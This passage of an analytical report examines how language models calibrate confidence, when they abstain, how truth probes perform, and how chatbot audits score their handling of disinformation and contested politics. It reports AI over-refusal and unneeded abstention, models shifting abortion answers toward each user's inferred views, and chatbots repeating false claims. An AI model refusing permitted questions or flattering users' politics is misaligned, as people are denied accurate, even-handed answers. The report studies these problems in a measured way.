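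But this signal predicts whether the model will succeed, not whether a particular claim is true. The probe works before the model answers, so it may partly measure how hard a question looks. That helps in mathematics, where long problems tend to be harder. It would help less with a question like whether coughing can stop a heart attack, which looks easy and can lead a model to give a confident wrong answer. Miao and Ungar found the two separate signals on TruthfulQA too, but they report the calibration gain only for mathematics. They also leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

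Another option is to train the model to state better numbers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a 4-billion-weight Qwen model and mathematics problems. In one version, the reward for each answer was

$$R = y - (p - y)^2$$

which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the answer's contribution to the Brier score. In the earlier example with 70 right answers out of 100, stating 90 percent earns an average reward of 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, and stating 70 percent earns 0.49. The model therefore gains both from being right more often and from stating its confidence accurately.

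On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions unrelated to the training problems, the small model answered far fewer questions correctly than xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its calibration error was similar. A model can therefore learn to estimate its own reliability on one subject and apply that skill to another, even where it has learned few of the facts. The experiment did not test whether the skill also carries over to widely repeated falsehoods.

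### Calibration across languages

A low ECE can be misleading in practice, as *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, October 2026) shows. The study tested confidence in 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, with each statement translated into every language so that the facts stayed the same. Its method compares the probability of a claim's wording after an introduction announcing a factual statement with its probability after one announcing a false statement. The higher the first probability is relative to the second, the higher the confidence that the claim is true.

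| Language | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 | 0.78 | 0.231 |
| Spanish | 0.140 | 0.73 | 0.238 |
| Thai | 0.064 | 0.60 | 0.246 |
| Hindi | 0.060 | 0.58 | 0.248 |

Confidence was most reliable in Hindi and least reliable in English when measured by ECE, but the order was reversed when measured by AUROC, and the Hindi AUROC scores were only a little better than guessing. Stating 50 percent for every claim always gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the Hindi score is very close to that, so the method likely gave most Hindi claims a probability near 50 percent. If about half the claims are true, such probabilities are well calibrated but hardly help anyone decide which claims to believe.

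P(True) had the same weakness in Hindi and Thai. The standard version's AUROC averaged 0.59 across the eight languages. A version that counted only the words "True" and "False" matched the new method's average of 0.69, but its average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for the new method. A developer who relied on ECE alone could conclude that the assistant should answer most freely in Hindi, where these signals are worst at separating true claims from false ones.

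### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because developers select and train them using tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose two models can reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first model abstains on the other 40 and scores 60, with no errors. The second guesses, scores 70 on average and makes 30 errors. A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks the second model higher. If the leaderboard subtracted a point for each error, the second model would score 40 and rank below the first.

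*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, gives a real example. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question in SimpleQA and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

They also tried a simple safeguard on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, because they withheld some right answers. A developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave the safeguard out.

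The incentive clearly exists, but it is unclear how much of the error it causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentives as causes without separating them experimentally. Part of their argument also shows that base models tend to invent answers about facts that appear only once in the training text, such as an obscure person's birthday. The errors that matter most on contested topics are different, because popular falsehoods appear in that text many times.

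The incentives may be reversed on political questions, because developers' rules for sensitive subjects can reward an assistant for declining to answer, however likely it is to be right. It could then guess too often about birthdays and decline to answer too often about vaccines. A single instruction to be more or less cautious would make one of these problems worse.

### Abstaining on unanswerable questions

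*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some lack a necessary detail, such as the weight of a dog that needs a dose of medicine. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer. The main measure is how often a model abstained on these questions.

The 20 models, released in 2024 and early 2025, varied widely. Some abstained almost every time on a set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Average abstention was almost the same for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights.

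Reasoning training, which teaches models to work through a problem at length before answering, made models worse at abstaining. Two models with this training abstained 24 percent less on average than the same models without it. Abstention also declined in mathematics, the subject this training improves most. When researchers removed the information needed to solve a problem, the reasoning models often invented it. The models sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answer, much as a model's stated confidence can fail to reflect its internal signal of accuracy.

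This result may not hold for newer models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models to classify 200 invented microbes and told them to reply "NA" if they didn't recognise a name. GPT-5, a reasoning model, correctly replied "NA" for 97.5 percent of the names, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano did so for 99.5 percent. The worst model, Llama 3.2 3B, did so for 8 percent. But an unfamiliar name is an easy cue, and telling models how to abstain can itself make a great difference.

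### How the format of a question changes abstention

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* tested three commercial models on logic problems, first with the options "True" and "False", then with "Unknown" added. Every problem had a definite answer, but the models chose "Unknown" 34.5 percent of the time when it was available, and their average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

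Models chose random words such as "Cerulean" nearly as often as "Unknown", and one model's output described the word as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions had only a small effect.

The researchers then removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so they had often declined to answer problems they could solve. But their accuracy on the full set was about 79 percent, so they had abstained more on problems that were harder for them, and some of that abstention reflected real uncertainty. Whether 66 percent is good enough to answer depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, which a logic test doesn't specify.

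### Do models follow a stated scoring rule?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the cost in the prompt. Under their rule, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns *t*, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds *t*. Moon tested whether models follow this rule, using trivia questions and 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Half of the tests added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". On average, the models abstained this often:

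| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a large effect, while the value of *t* had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less as the reward for abstaining rose. Some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed estimate of the chance of being right. For example, a model might decline a question at one threshold but answer it at a higher one. Such inconsistencies affected 13.5 percent of the questions on average, and 40 percent in one model version.

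The models' poor estimates of their own accuracy can't fully explain this. Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They scored an average of 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two somewhat larger models did much better on this test but still hardly changed how often they abstained when answering questions themselves.

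Frontier models follow the rule better, but still not well. As Moon summarises, the four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as *t* rose. But with *t* at 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that always abstained would have.

Training models on the rule has had mixed results. Wu and colleagues varied the threshold during training and stated it in each prompt, but their model's abstention rate hardly depended on it, so they rewarded accurate stated confidence instead. Moon trained one model to answer or abstain according to thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered only 1 percent of the questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 90 percent, which shows that a user's request for a short answer can remove an assistant's caution.

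### Deciding outside the model

A developer can avoid these problems by letting the model answer every question and having separate software decide which answers to show. Moon tried this with P(True), adjusted using labelled answers. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9 reduced the share of answers released from 46 to 17 to 4 percent, and increased the share of released answers that were right from 71 to 82 to 89 percent.

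Terven and colleagues trained a second copy of the model to judge the first one's answers. On trivia questions, they compared this judge with an adjusted P(True) filter at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. With the judge, the share of questions answered rose from 20 to 31 percent, and the share of released answers that were wrong fell from 23 to 15 percent. A better judge can therefore let an assistant answer more questions with a lower error rate, which is what people who argue for less caution want.

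Neither method carried over reliably to new questions. Terven and colleagues applied their judge to a second set of factual questions without readjusting it, and it scored worse than always abstaining. Moon's filter, adjusted on one trivia set and tested on another that included many obscure subjects, had the same problem at a threshold of 0.75. Both tests moved between sets of short factual questions with agreed answers, which is a much smaller change than moving from trivia to disputed political claims.

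### How close these tests come to contested claims

None of these studies measured calibration on politically disputed claims. They mostly used mathematics, trivia, logic problems and plain statements of fact. TruthfulQA's misconceptions are the closest match to questions that evidence has settled but the public still disputes. Abbasli and colleagues' result suggests that a model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy there, even if it is a good guide on trivia.

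*AbstentionBench* comes closer to contested topics in some of its datasets, which include moral dilemmas, matters of opinion and questions with no agreed answer. Models did better on questions with unknown answers, which is encouraging for subjects like the Bronze Age collapse, than on matters of opinion and false premises. But the benchmark counts pointing out a false premise as abstention. If a parent asked why vaccines cause autism, the reply "They don't" would count as holding back, although it answers the parent directly. The scores therefore can't show whether assistants decline too often on such questions.

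Calibration has no meaning for pure disputes of value, because they have no right answers. For disputed questions that evidence has settled, developers could measure it in the usual way, by comparing an assistant's stated confidence with its accuracy, separately for each topic. They would need more answers than a typical test contains. If an assistant gets 90 of 100 vaccine questions right, the margin of error is about six percentage points. To tell whether an assistant that states 98 percent confidence is right 98 percent of the time or only 95, they would need to grade several hundred answers on that topic.

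## How do deployed chatbots handle disinformation and political disputes?

Audits of public chatbots rarely grade several hundred answers on one topic, but they test the whole product, including web search and the company's filters, on false claims circulating at the time. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, has run such audits since July 2024. In each round it gives every chatbot 30 prompts based on ten false claims, according to its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor*. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* lists three kinds of prompt: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard then classifies each answer as a debunk, a repetition of the false claim or a non-response.

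### Fewer refusals, more falsehoods

Between August 2024 and August 2025, the non-response rate of ten leading chatbots fell from 31 percent to zero, while the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18 to 35 percent. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) calls this a structural trade-off in which chatbots that search the web no longer decline to answer but treat unreliable sites as credible.

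This looks like direct evidence against less caution. But the same figures imply that debunks also rose, from 51 to 65 percent, and other months give a different picture. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, reported the results for June 2025, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) those for July:

| Round | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
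|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025, it would have found that non-responses fell by 26 percentage points and falsehoods rose by only 2. Each round uses new claims, so part of any change reflects that month's news. NewsGuard suggested that July was easier because it had fewer fast-moving events. The June and July rounds also included an eleventh chatbot.

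We can't tell even from the August figures how many errors came from answering more often. In August 2024, the chatbots answered 69 percent of the prompts and repeated a falsehood in 26 percent of those answers (18/69). If they had answered the remaining prompts equally badly, the overall rate would have been 26 percent, and something else would have to explain the other 9 points of the increase. If they did no better or worse on the prompts they already answered, they must have repeated a falsehood on 55 percent (17/31) of the prompts they used to decline.

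Web search became more common in chatbots during the same period, and developers released new models and changed their policies. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it had reinforced the principle that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion". To separate the effects of these changes, an auditor would have to give the same prompts to the same model with search on and off, and with and without permission to abstain.

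Answering more often can't explain why at least one chatbot, Perplexity, got worse. It debunked every false claim in August 2024, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, so it had no refusals to replace with answers. A year later, it repeated the false claim in almost half of its answers. Claude repeated false claims least often in 2025, in 10 percent of its answers, the same rate as the year before. With 30 answers from each chatbot, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points for Perplexity and 11 for Claude. The true margins are probably larger, because a chatbot that is wrong about a claim will often fail on all three prompts about it.

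Also, a third of the prompts are attempts to produce disinformation. A chatbot that writes a fake news story on request has failed a safety test but may not have made a factual mistake. So the 35 percent figure doesn't measure how often people who ask ordinary questions get false answers.

Search can mislead a chatbot even when the results come from established news outlets, as happened with one of the June claims. During the war between Israel and Iran, social media users claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane secretly landing in Iran. *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au, to which NewsGuard gives its highest reliability score, both repeated the claim. Six days after it first appeared, six of the 11 chatbots presented it as fact. Talbot and Olson's colleagues had checked the flight records and contacted the tracking company, which confirmed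 that no plane from the airline in question had entered Iranian airspace. A chatbot that only reads published text can't do this kind of checking.

NewsGuard's explanation is that chatbots seem to treat frequent repetition of a claim as a sign that it is reliable. This would be the popularity problem again, but in search results instead of the model's weights. NewsGuard inferred this explanation from the chatbots' answers, since it can't observe how they choose between sources.

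NewsGuard's "fail rate," which adds non-responses to false answers, improved from 49 percent to 35 over the year, as NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in a press release. The fail rate counts declining to answer as just as bad as repeating Russian propaganda, while the headline figure of 35 percent counts declining as harmless. Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on which assumption is closer to the truth.

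NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, because high failure rates make its services easier to sell. It licenses its database of false claims to AI companies and sells them red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. It advertises that its red-teaming reduces failures by two thirds or more. This doesn't make the audits wrong, but NewsGuard also picks the claims, writes the prompts and grades the answers.

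The 2026 rounds don't show a clear trend. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time in January, lower than in August 2025 but about the same as in June 2025. NewsGuard ran another round on ten claims in May 2026, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

An error rate is more informative when compared with that of whatever people would otherwise use. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR published a test that made this comparison, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, designed with NewsGuard. Researchers took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each, and put all 30 to six popular chatbots with web access. They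 did not use malicious prompts.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It called answers that met only some of these criteria "muddled" and counted them as failures. The chatbots still debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot pointed out that the premise was false.

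When NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting only the worst failures, chatbots failed less often. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant results on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard is generous to search engines, because one sound link is enough to pass, even though a user might not click on it.

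The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the ones they appeared for. Both companies combine a language model with a search engine, so web access doesn't determine how well a model handles disinformation.

Some of the muddled answers show why a caveat can't always correct a misleading answer. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had published no such report. Meta AI did add that it had found no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped after the first would have seen the false claim attributed to a reputable source and missed the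 caveat.

Google objected that the questions were rare and didn't represent normal use. This does limit the result, which shows how chatbots handle this kind of propaganda but not how often users come across it. Comparing the result with NewsGuard's 35 percent also wouldn't show a year of progress, because the prompts, claims and chatbots were all different.

### What a model can do without search

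The Institute of the Estonian Language published a benchmark in June 2026 that tests models without search. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes how the institute tested 60 models on 75 questions in three languages. The questions cover 14 Russian propaganda narratives and use neutral, biased or manipulative wording. Each answer gets a score from 1 to 5, where 1 means the model repeated Russian talking points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with an overall score of 95.2, followed by Claude Opus 4.7. Models from the French company Mistral were in the bottom third.

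The grader was also a Claude model, Opus 4.5. A model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, so this could have favoured Anthropic. Disinformation experts from Propastop validated the grader, which makes large errors less likely, but it could agree with experts in general and still give Claude models a small advantage. Regrading the answers with another company's model would test for this. Claude also had the lowest rate of false claims in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, so grader bias probably doesn't explain its whole lead.

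Tests without search measure a model's own knowledge more directly, because the model can use only what it learned in training. That training probably included rebuttals of the better-known narratives as well as the narratives themselves. The high scores show that the best models can already use this information in their answers, even when a question is slanted. For these models and narratives, an internal truth signal would have few errors left to correct. Lower-scoring models may contain accurate information that they don't use, or they may never have learned it, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two.

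Tests of chatbots with web search mostly use recent claims. A model that finished training before June 2025 had no information in its weights about flights into Iran that month, so its false answer about the cargo plane did not come from suppressing what it had learned. The errors in NewsGuard's and NPR's audits are therefore poor evidence that models contain better information than they output, though they are better evidence about how chatbots choose and weigh sources.

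A later NewsGuard audit supports this. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims. When asked neutral or leading questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 24 percent of the time in English and 33 percent in Mandarin. One question was whether millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach their president. Mistral's chatbot answered in English that there was no credible evidence of this, but in Mandarin it said yes and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency.

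The subject mattered even more than the language. The chatbots repeated 35 percent of the false claims about Taiwan but 20 percent of those about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media dominate the available sources. NPR describes a similar finding by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

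The comparison between languages doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the share of state media in the training text also differs by language. Three of the 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT, did worse in English than in Mandarin. NewsGuard tested Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which were old versions by July 2026, so those results may not apply to their successors.

### Errors in answers about elections

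Disinformation audits check whether a chatbot accepts one false claim. Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots' answers on news topics, tested more broadly for accuracy, bias and choice of sources. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported that 90 percent of the answers about elections failed at least one of these three tests, and nearly 36 percent contained a factual error.

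The 90 percent figure looks far worse than NPR's results mostly because of the standard used. More than half of the election answers must have failed only for bias or sources, which are harder to judge than facts. The figure for factual errors also depends on how many claims each answer makes. If an answer makes nine factual claims and each has a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 percent. An answer with one wrong date would also count the same as one that names the wrong winner.

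Still, an error rate of 36 percent matters when deciding how chatbots should answer. A chatbot could correctly reject a rumour about stolen ballots and then give the wrong deadline for registering to vote. A probe that scored only the claim about the ballots would miss this mistake. A developer would have to check each claim separately, and many, such as this year's deadline, would depend on current documents.

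### Who gets an answer about abortion

Audits can test whether a chatbot treats users alike on disputes of value, although they can't count errors there. Timoneda ran such a test in September 2026, using 7,500 scripted conversations and six systems. In the part on abortion, a simulated user revealed one of five positions, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, while chatting about the subject. The user then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice more for a direct answer. In another set of conversations, the user asked the question without revealing a position.

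Two language models judged whether each answer took a position and, if it did, scored it from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda then calculated the slope, which is how much the score changed with each step along the five positions. A positive slope means the system's answers moved towards the user's side.

| System | Refused to take a position | Change in score per step | Answers scored |
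|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 649 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 178 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 135 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 65 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | – | 0 |

GPT-5.5's slope implies a difference of about 3 points on the scale between its answers to strongly conservative and strongly liberal users, who are four steps apart. On average, it told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strongly conservative users a compromise. All five systems that ever took a position tended to mirror the user, but for the four that usually refused, this result is based on a minority of answers. If the refused answers had all taken whatever positions most weakened the pattern, only GPT-5.5's slope would still be above zero.

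Refusals could be uneven too. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Consistent refusal didn't guarantee neutrality either. Gemma never answered the abortion question directly, but earlier in the conversation its replies to strongly liberal users leaned towards their side.

Timoneda counts a two-sided account as a refusal, which means many of these users got the arguments but no verdict. The judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the models tested, but the main results held when Timoneda used either judge alone. A more serious limitation is that Timoneda reached the commercial models through their developers' APIs and ran the others locally, while the chatbots the public uses may have extra instructions and filters.

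All six systems took the user's side on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which shows that they can take sides and that their refusal to do so on abortion reflects a policy. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave firm answers whatever the user believed. Grok was the most accommodating towards climate sceptics.

Most of these systems therefore already answer directly when evidence settles the question, and hold back mainly on disputes about values. An internal representation of truth is no reason for them to start taking sides in those disputes.

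Some refusals withhold facts. Timoneda cites a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 percent in English. The evidence about Putin doesn't change with the language of the question, so the difference probably came from the company's filters or training. The company would have to change its policy to remove refusals like these, whether or not a probe showed that the model represents truth internally.

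### What the published rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their assistants should handle contested subjects. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) bars the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own and lists "refusal to engage with controversial topics" as a possible form of steering. On factual questions, the assistant should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. But it should state clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. It should also avoid "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view.

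These rules come from the October 2025 version of the document, which OpenAI has since revised. The rule on factual questions was still in place when the company quoted it to NPR in 2026. GPT-5.5's answers on abortion seem to depart from the rule on moral questions, although Timoneda counted endorsing a compromise as taking a position.

Under the Spec, when a subject has several sides, the assistant should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". This rule could cause trouble on contested topics because acceptance and evidence can conflict. Many people may accept disinformation that has no evidence behind it, and the rule doesn't specify how to weigh the two.

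Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules out "epistemic cowardice" as a failure of honesty, defining it as giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people. Claude may keep its opinions to itself, and it should be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people at once. It should also be calibrated, expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. On the vaccine question, this rule would allow Claude to contradict the CDC's web page, but also the World Health Organization, so it helps only if Claude judges the evidence well.

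Timoneda notes that neither company's published guidance covers how an assistant should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. Both companies say they are committed to neutrality, but their models' answers on abortion depended on who was asking.

A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to be truthful when users want factual information, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second principle requires ideological neutrality and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma. The order applies only to federal purchases, but a company that sells the same model to the government and the public may follow the rules for both.

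Taken literally, the truth-seeking principle supports direct answers on settled questions and stated uncertainty on open ones. It doesn't specify who decides which sources are reliable or when they contradict each other. An agency that relied on the CDC's current page could treat the link between vaccines and autism as uncertain and mark down a model for saying there is no link. The order also directs agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to charge suppliers the cost of shutting a model down if the agency cancels because the model doesn't comply. A supplier to such an agency would have a financial reason to hedge on vaccines, whatever the evidence shows.

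## When would an internal truth signal justify answering instead of abstaining?

The companies' published rules don't specify how likely an assistant should be to be right before it answers a disputed question. Decision theory gives a simple rule. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs *c*, and abstaining is worth 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth on average

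$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, *c* is 3 and the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.75. *c* might be 1 for a pub quiz question, which gives a threshold of 0.5, and 99 for a question about the dose of a dangerous medicine, which gives a threshold of 0.99.

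Kalai and colleagues do the same calculation in reverse, choosing a threshold *t* and then setting the penalty for a mistake at *t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty is 3 points for a threshold of 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. They write that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the product and its users.

A developer can't avoid choosing a value of *c*, though, because any policy on when to answer implies one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, answered if its confidence was above about 39 percent. Assuming its confidence was accurate, that cutoff would be best only if a wrong answer did about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one did good. Few people would accept that ratio for medical questions.

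The threshold also depends on the choice to value abstaining at zero. If abstaining leaves the user worse off by *d*, for instance because they go on believing a falsehood, the threshold falls to (*c* − *d*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* at 3 and *d* at 1, it is 0.5 instead of 0.75. NewsGuard's "fail rate" counts a non-response the same as a repeated falsehood, which in effect sets *d* equal to *c*. The threshold is then zero, so the assistant should answer every question, however unlikely it is to be right.

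### A worked example

In an invented example, an assistant faces 1,000 questions on a contested topic, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. If it answered them all, it would get 700 right and 300 wrong and score 700 − 3 × 300 = −200. Its 70 percent accuracy is below the 75 percent threshold, so it abstains.

The developer then adds a probe that reads the model's activations after it drafts an answer, and either passes or blocks the draft. The probe passes 80 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones, so 560 right answers and 60 wrong ones get through. Of these 620 answers, 90.3 percent are right, so the assistant should give them, which means it now answers 62 percent of the questions. Only 37 percent of the blocked answers are right, so it should still abstain on those.

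Two worse probes give a different result. One is less accurate because the topic is unlike its training data. It passes 55 percent of the right answers and 45 percent of the wrong ones. The other still passes 80 percent of the right answers, but it also passes 70 percent of the wrong ones because it scores the model's mistaken beliefs as true.

| Probe | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Accuracy of passed answers | Total value of giving them |
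|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 560 | 60 | 90.3% | +380 |
| Weakened | 385 | 135 | 74.0% | −20 |
| Shares the model's errors | 560 | 210 | 72.7% | −70 |

Both of the worse probes carry some information, since the answers they pass are more accurate than the original 70 percent. But neither probe raises accuracy above 75 percent, so the assistant should keep abstaining on every question.

The general condition is easiest to write with odds. Let *q* be the model's accuracy on the topic without a probe, *a* the share of right answers that the probe passes, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it passes. The assistant should give the passed answers when

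$$\frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{a}{b} > c$$

The fraction *a*/*b* is a likelihood ratio: how much more often the probe passes a right answer than a wrong one. In the example, the odds of a right answer are 7 to 3, so the ratio must exceed 3 × 3/7, or about 1.29. The ratio is 4 for the strong probe, 1.22 for the weakened probe, and 1.14 for the probe that shares the model's errors. If the model's accuracy were 40 percent, the ratio would have to exceed 4.5, and even the strong probe would not be good enough.

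The same reasoning can make an assistant more cautious. Suppose the assistant is 90 percent accurate, so that without a probe it should answer all 1,000 questions. The strong probe would block 180 right answers and 80 wrong ones. Only 69 percent of these 260 answers are right, so the assistant should withhold them. A good truth signal changes which questions the assistant should abstain on, and whether it should then answer more or fewer overall depends on how accurate it was without the signal.

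### Where the probe makes the same mistakes as the model

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a probe that shares the model's errors. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences, such as one about the city where Barack Obama was born. A model might wrongly answer "Chicago" because it has learned to associate that city with Obama. It might also give a wrong birthplace for an obscure person because it has learned nothing about them.

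Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence. If the block changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as driven by an association. Probes on Llama's activations separated the other errors from correct answers very well, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUROC for errors driven by an association was only 0.58 to 0.69. The researchers conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the result is true.

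These errors are also more common on famous subjects. They made up about 1 percent of Llama's wrong answers on the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and 29 percent on those with the most. People write a great deal about most contested topics, so a probe that does well on obscure facts could do much worse on those topics. The comparison isn't exact, because an association between Obama and Chicago isn't a popular falsehood. The probe on the end of the sentence also used the model's last layer, where the truth signal is often weaker.

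Developers can sometimes make a weak probe useful by raising its cut-off. If a stricter version passed only 30 percent of the right answers in the example and 15 percent of the wrong ones, the ratio would be 2. Of the answers that passed, 82 percent would be right, and the assistant could answer about a quarter of the questions. This works only if the model's errors score lower than its best answers.

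In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) show how a cut-off for answering can fail. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on trivia and medical questions, and chose each cut-off to meet a target error rate. Some cut-offs were based on how much a model's answers varied. With Mistral's Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, no cut-off of this kind brought the error rate down to 15 percent without blocking nearly every answer, because the model gave some wrong answers as consistently as right ones.

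Adding a probe that predicted whether the answer would be correct lowered the error rate and brought it closer to the target. This is good evidence that activations can reveal some confident errors. The exception was the hardest medical test, where the model's accuracy was low and the probe did not reliably help. Phillips and colleagues warn that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a system will meet a strict error target.

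A developer therefore needs the likelihood ratio for the specific topic, at the cut-off the assistant will use. Ratios sometimes carry over from one set of questions to another. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on one set of mathematics problems worked nearly as well on another without adjustment. But the filters that Moon and Terven and colleagues tested did not carry over reliably, even between sets of trivia.

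### Three uses of a truth signal

People who cite truth probes to argue for less caution may be using them in three different ways, and the condition *q*/(1 − *q*) × *a*/*b* > *c* applies differently to each.

**Using probe results as general evidence that models are knowledgeable** gives the least support for answering more, because showing that probes can separate true statements from false ones doesn't supply any of the numbers in the condition. In the worked example, the 70 percent accuracy already reflects whatever knowledge the model used in its answers. Evidence that its activations contain more knowledge gives the developer at most a reason to look for a way to extract it.

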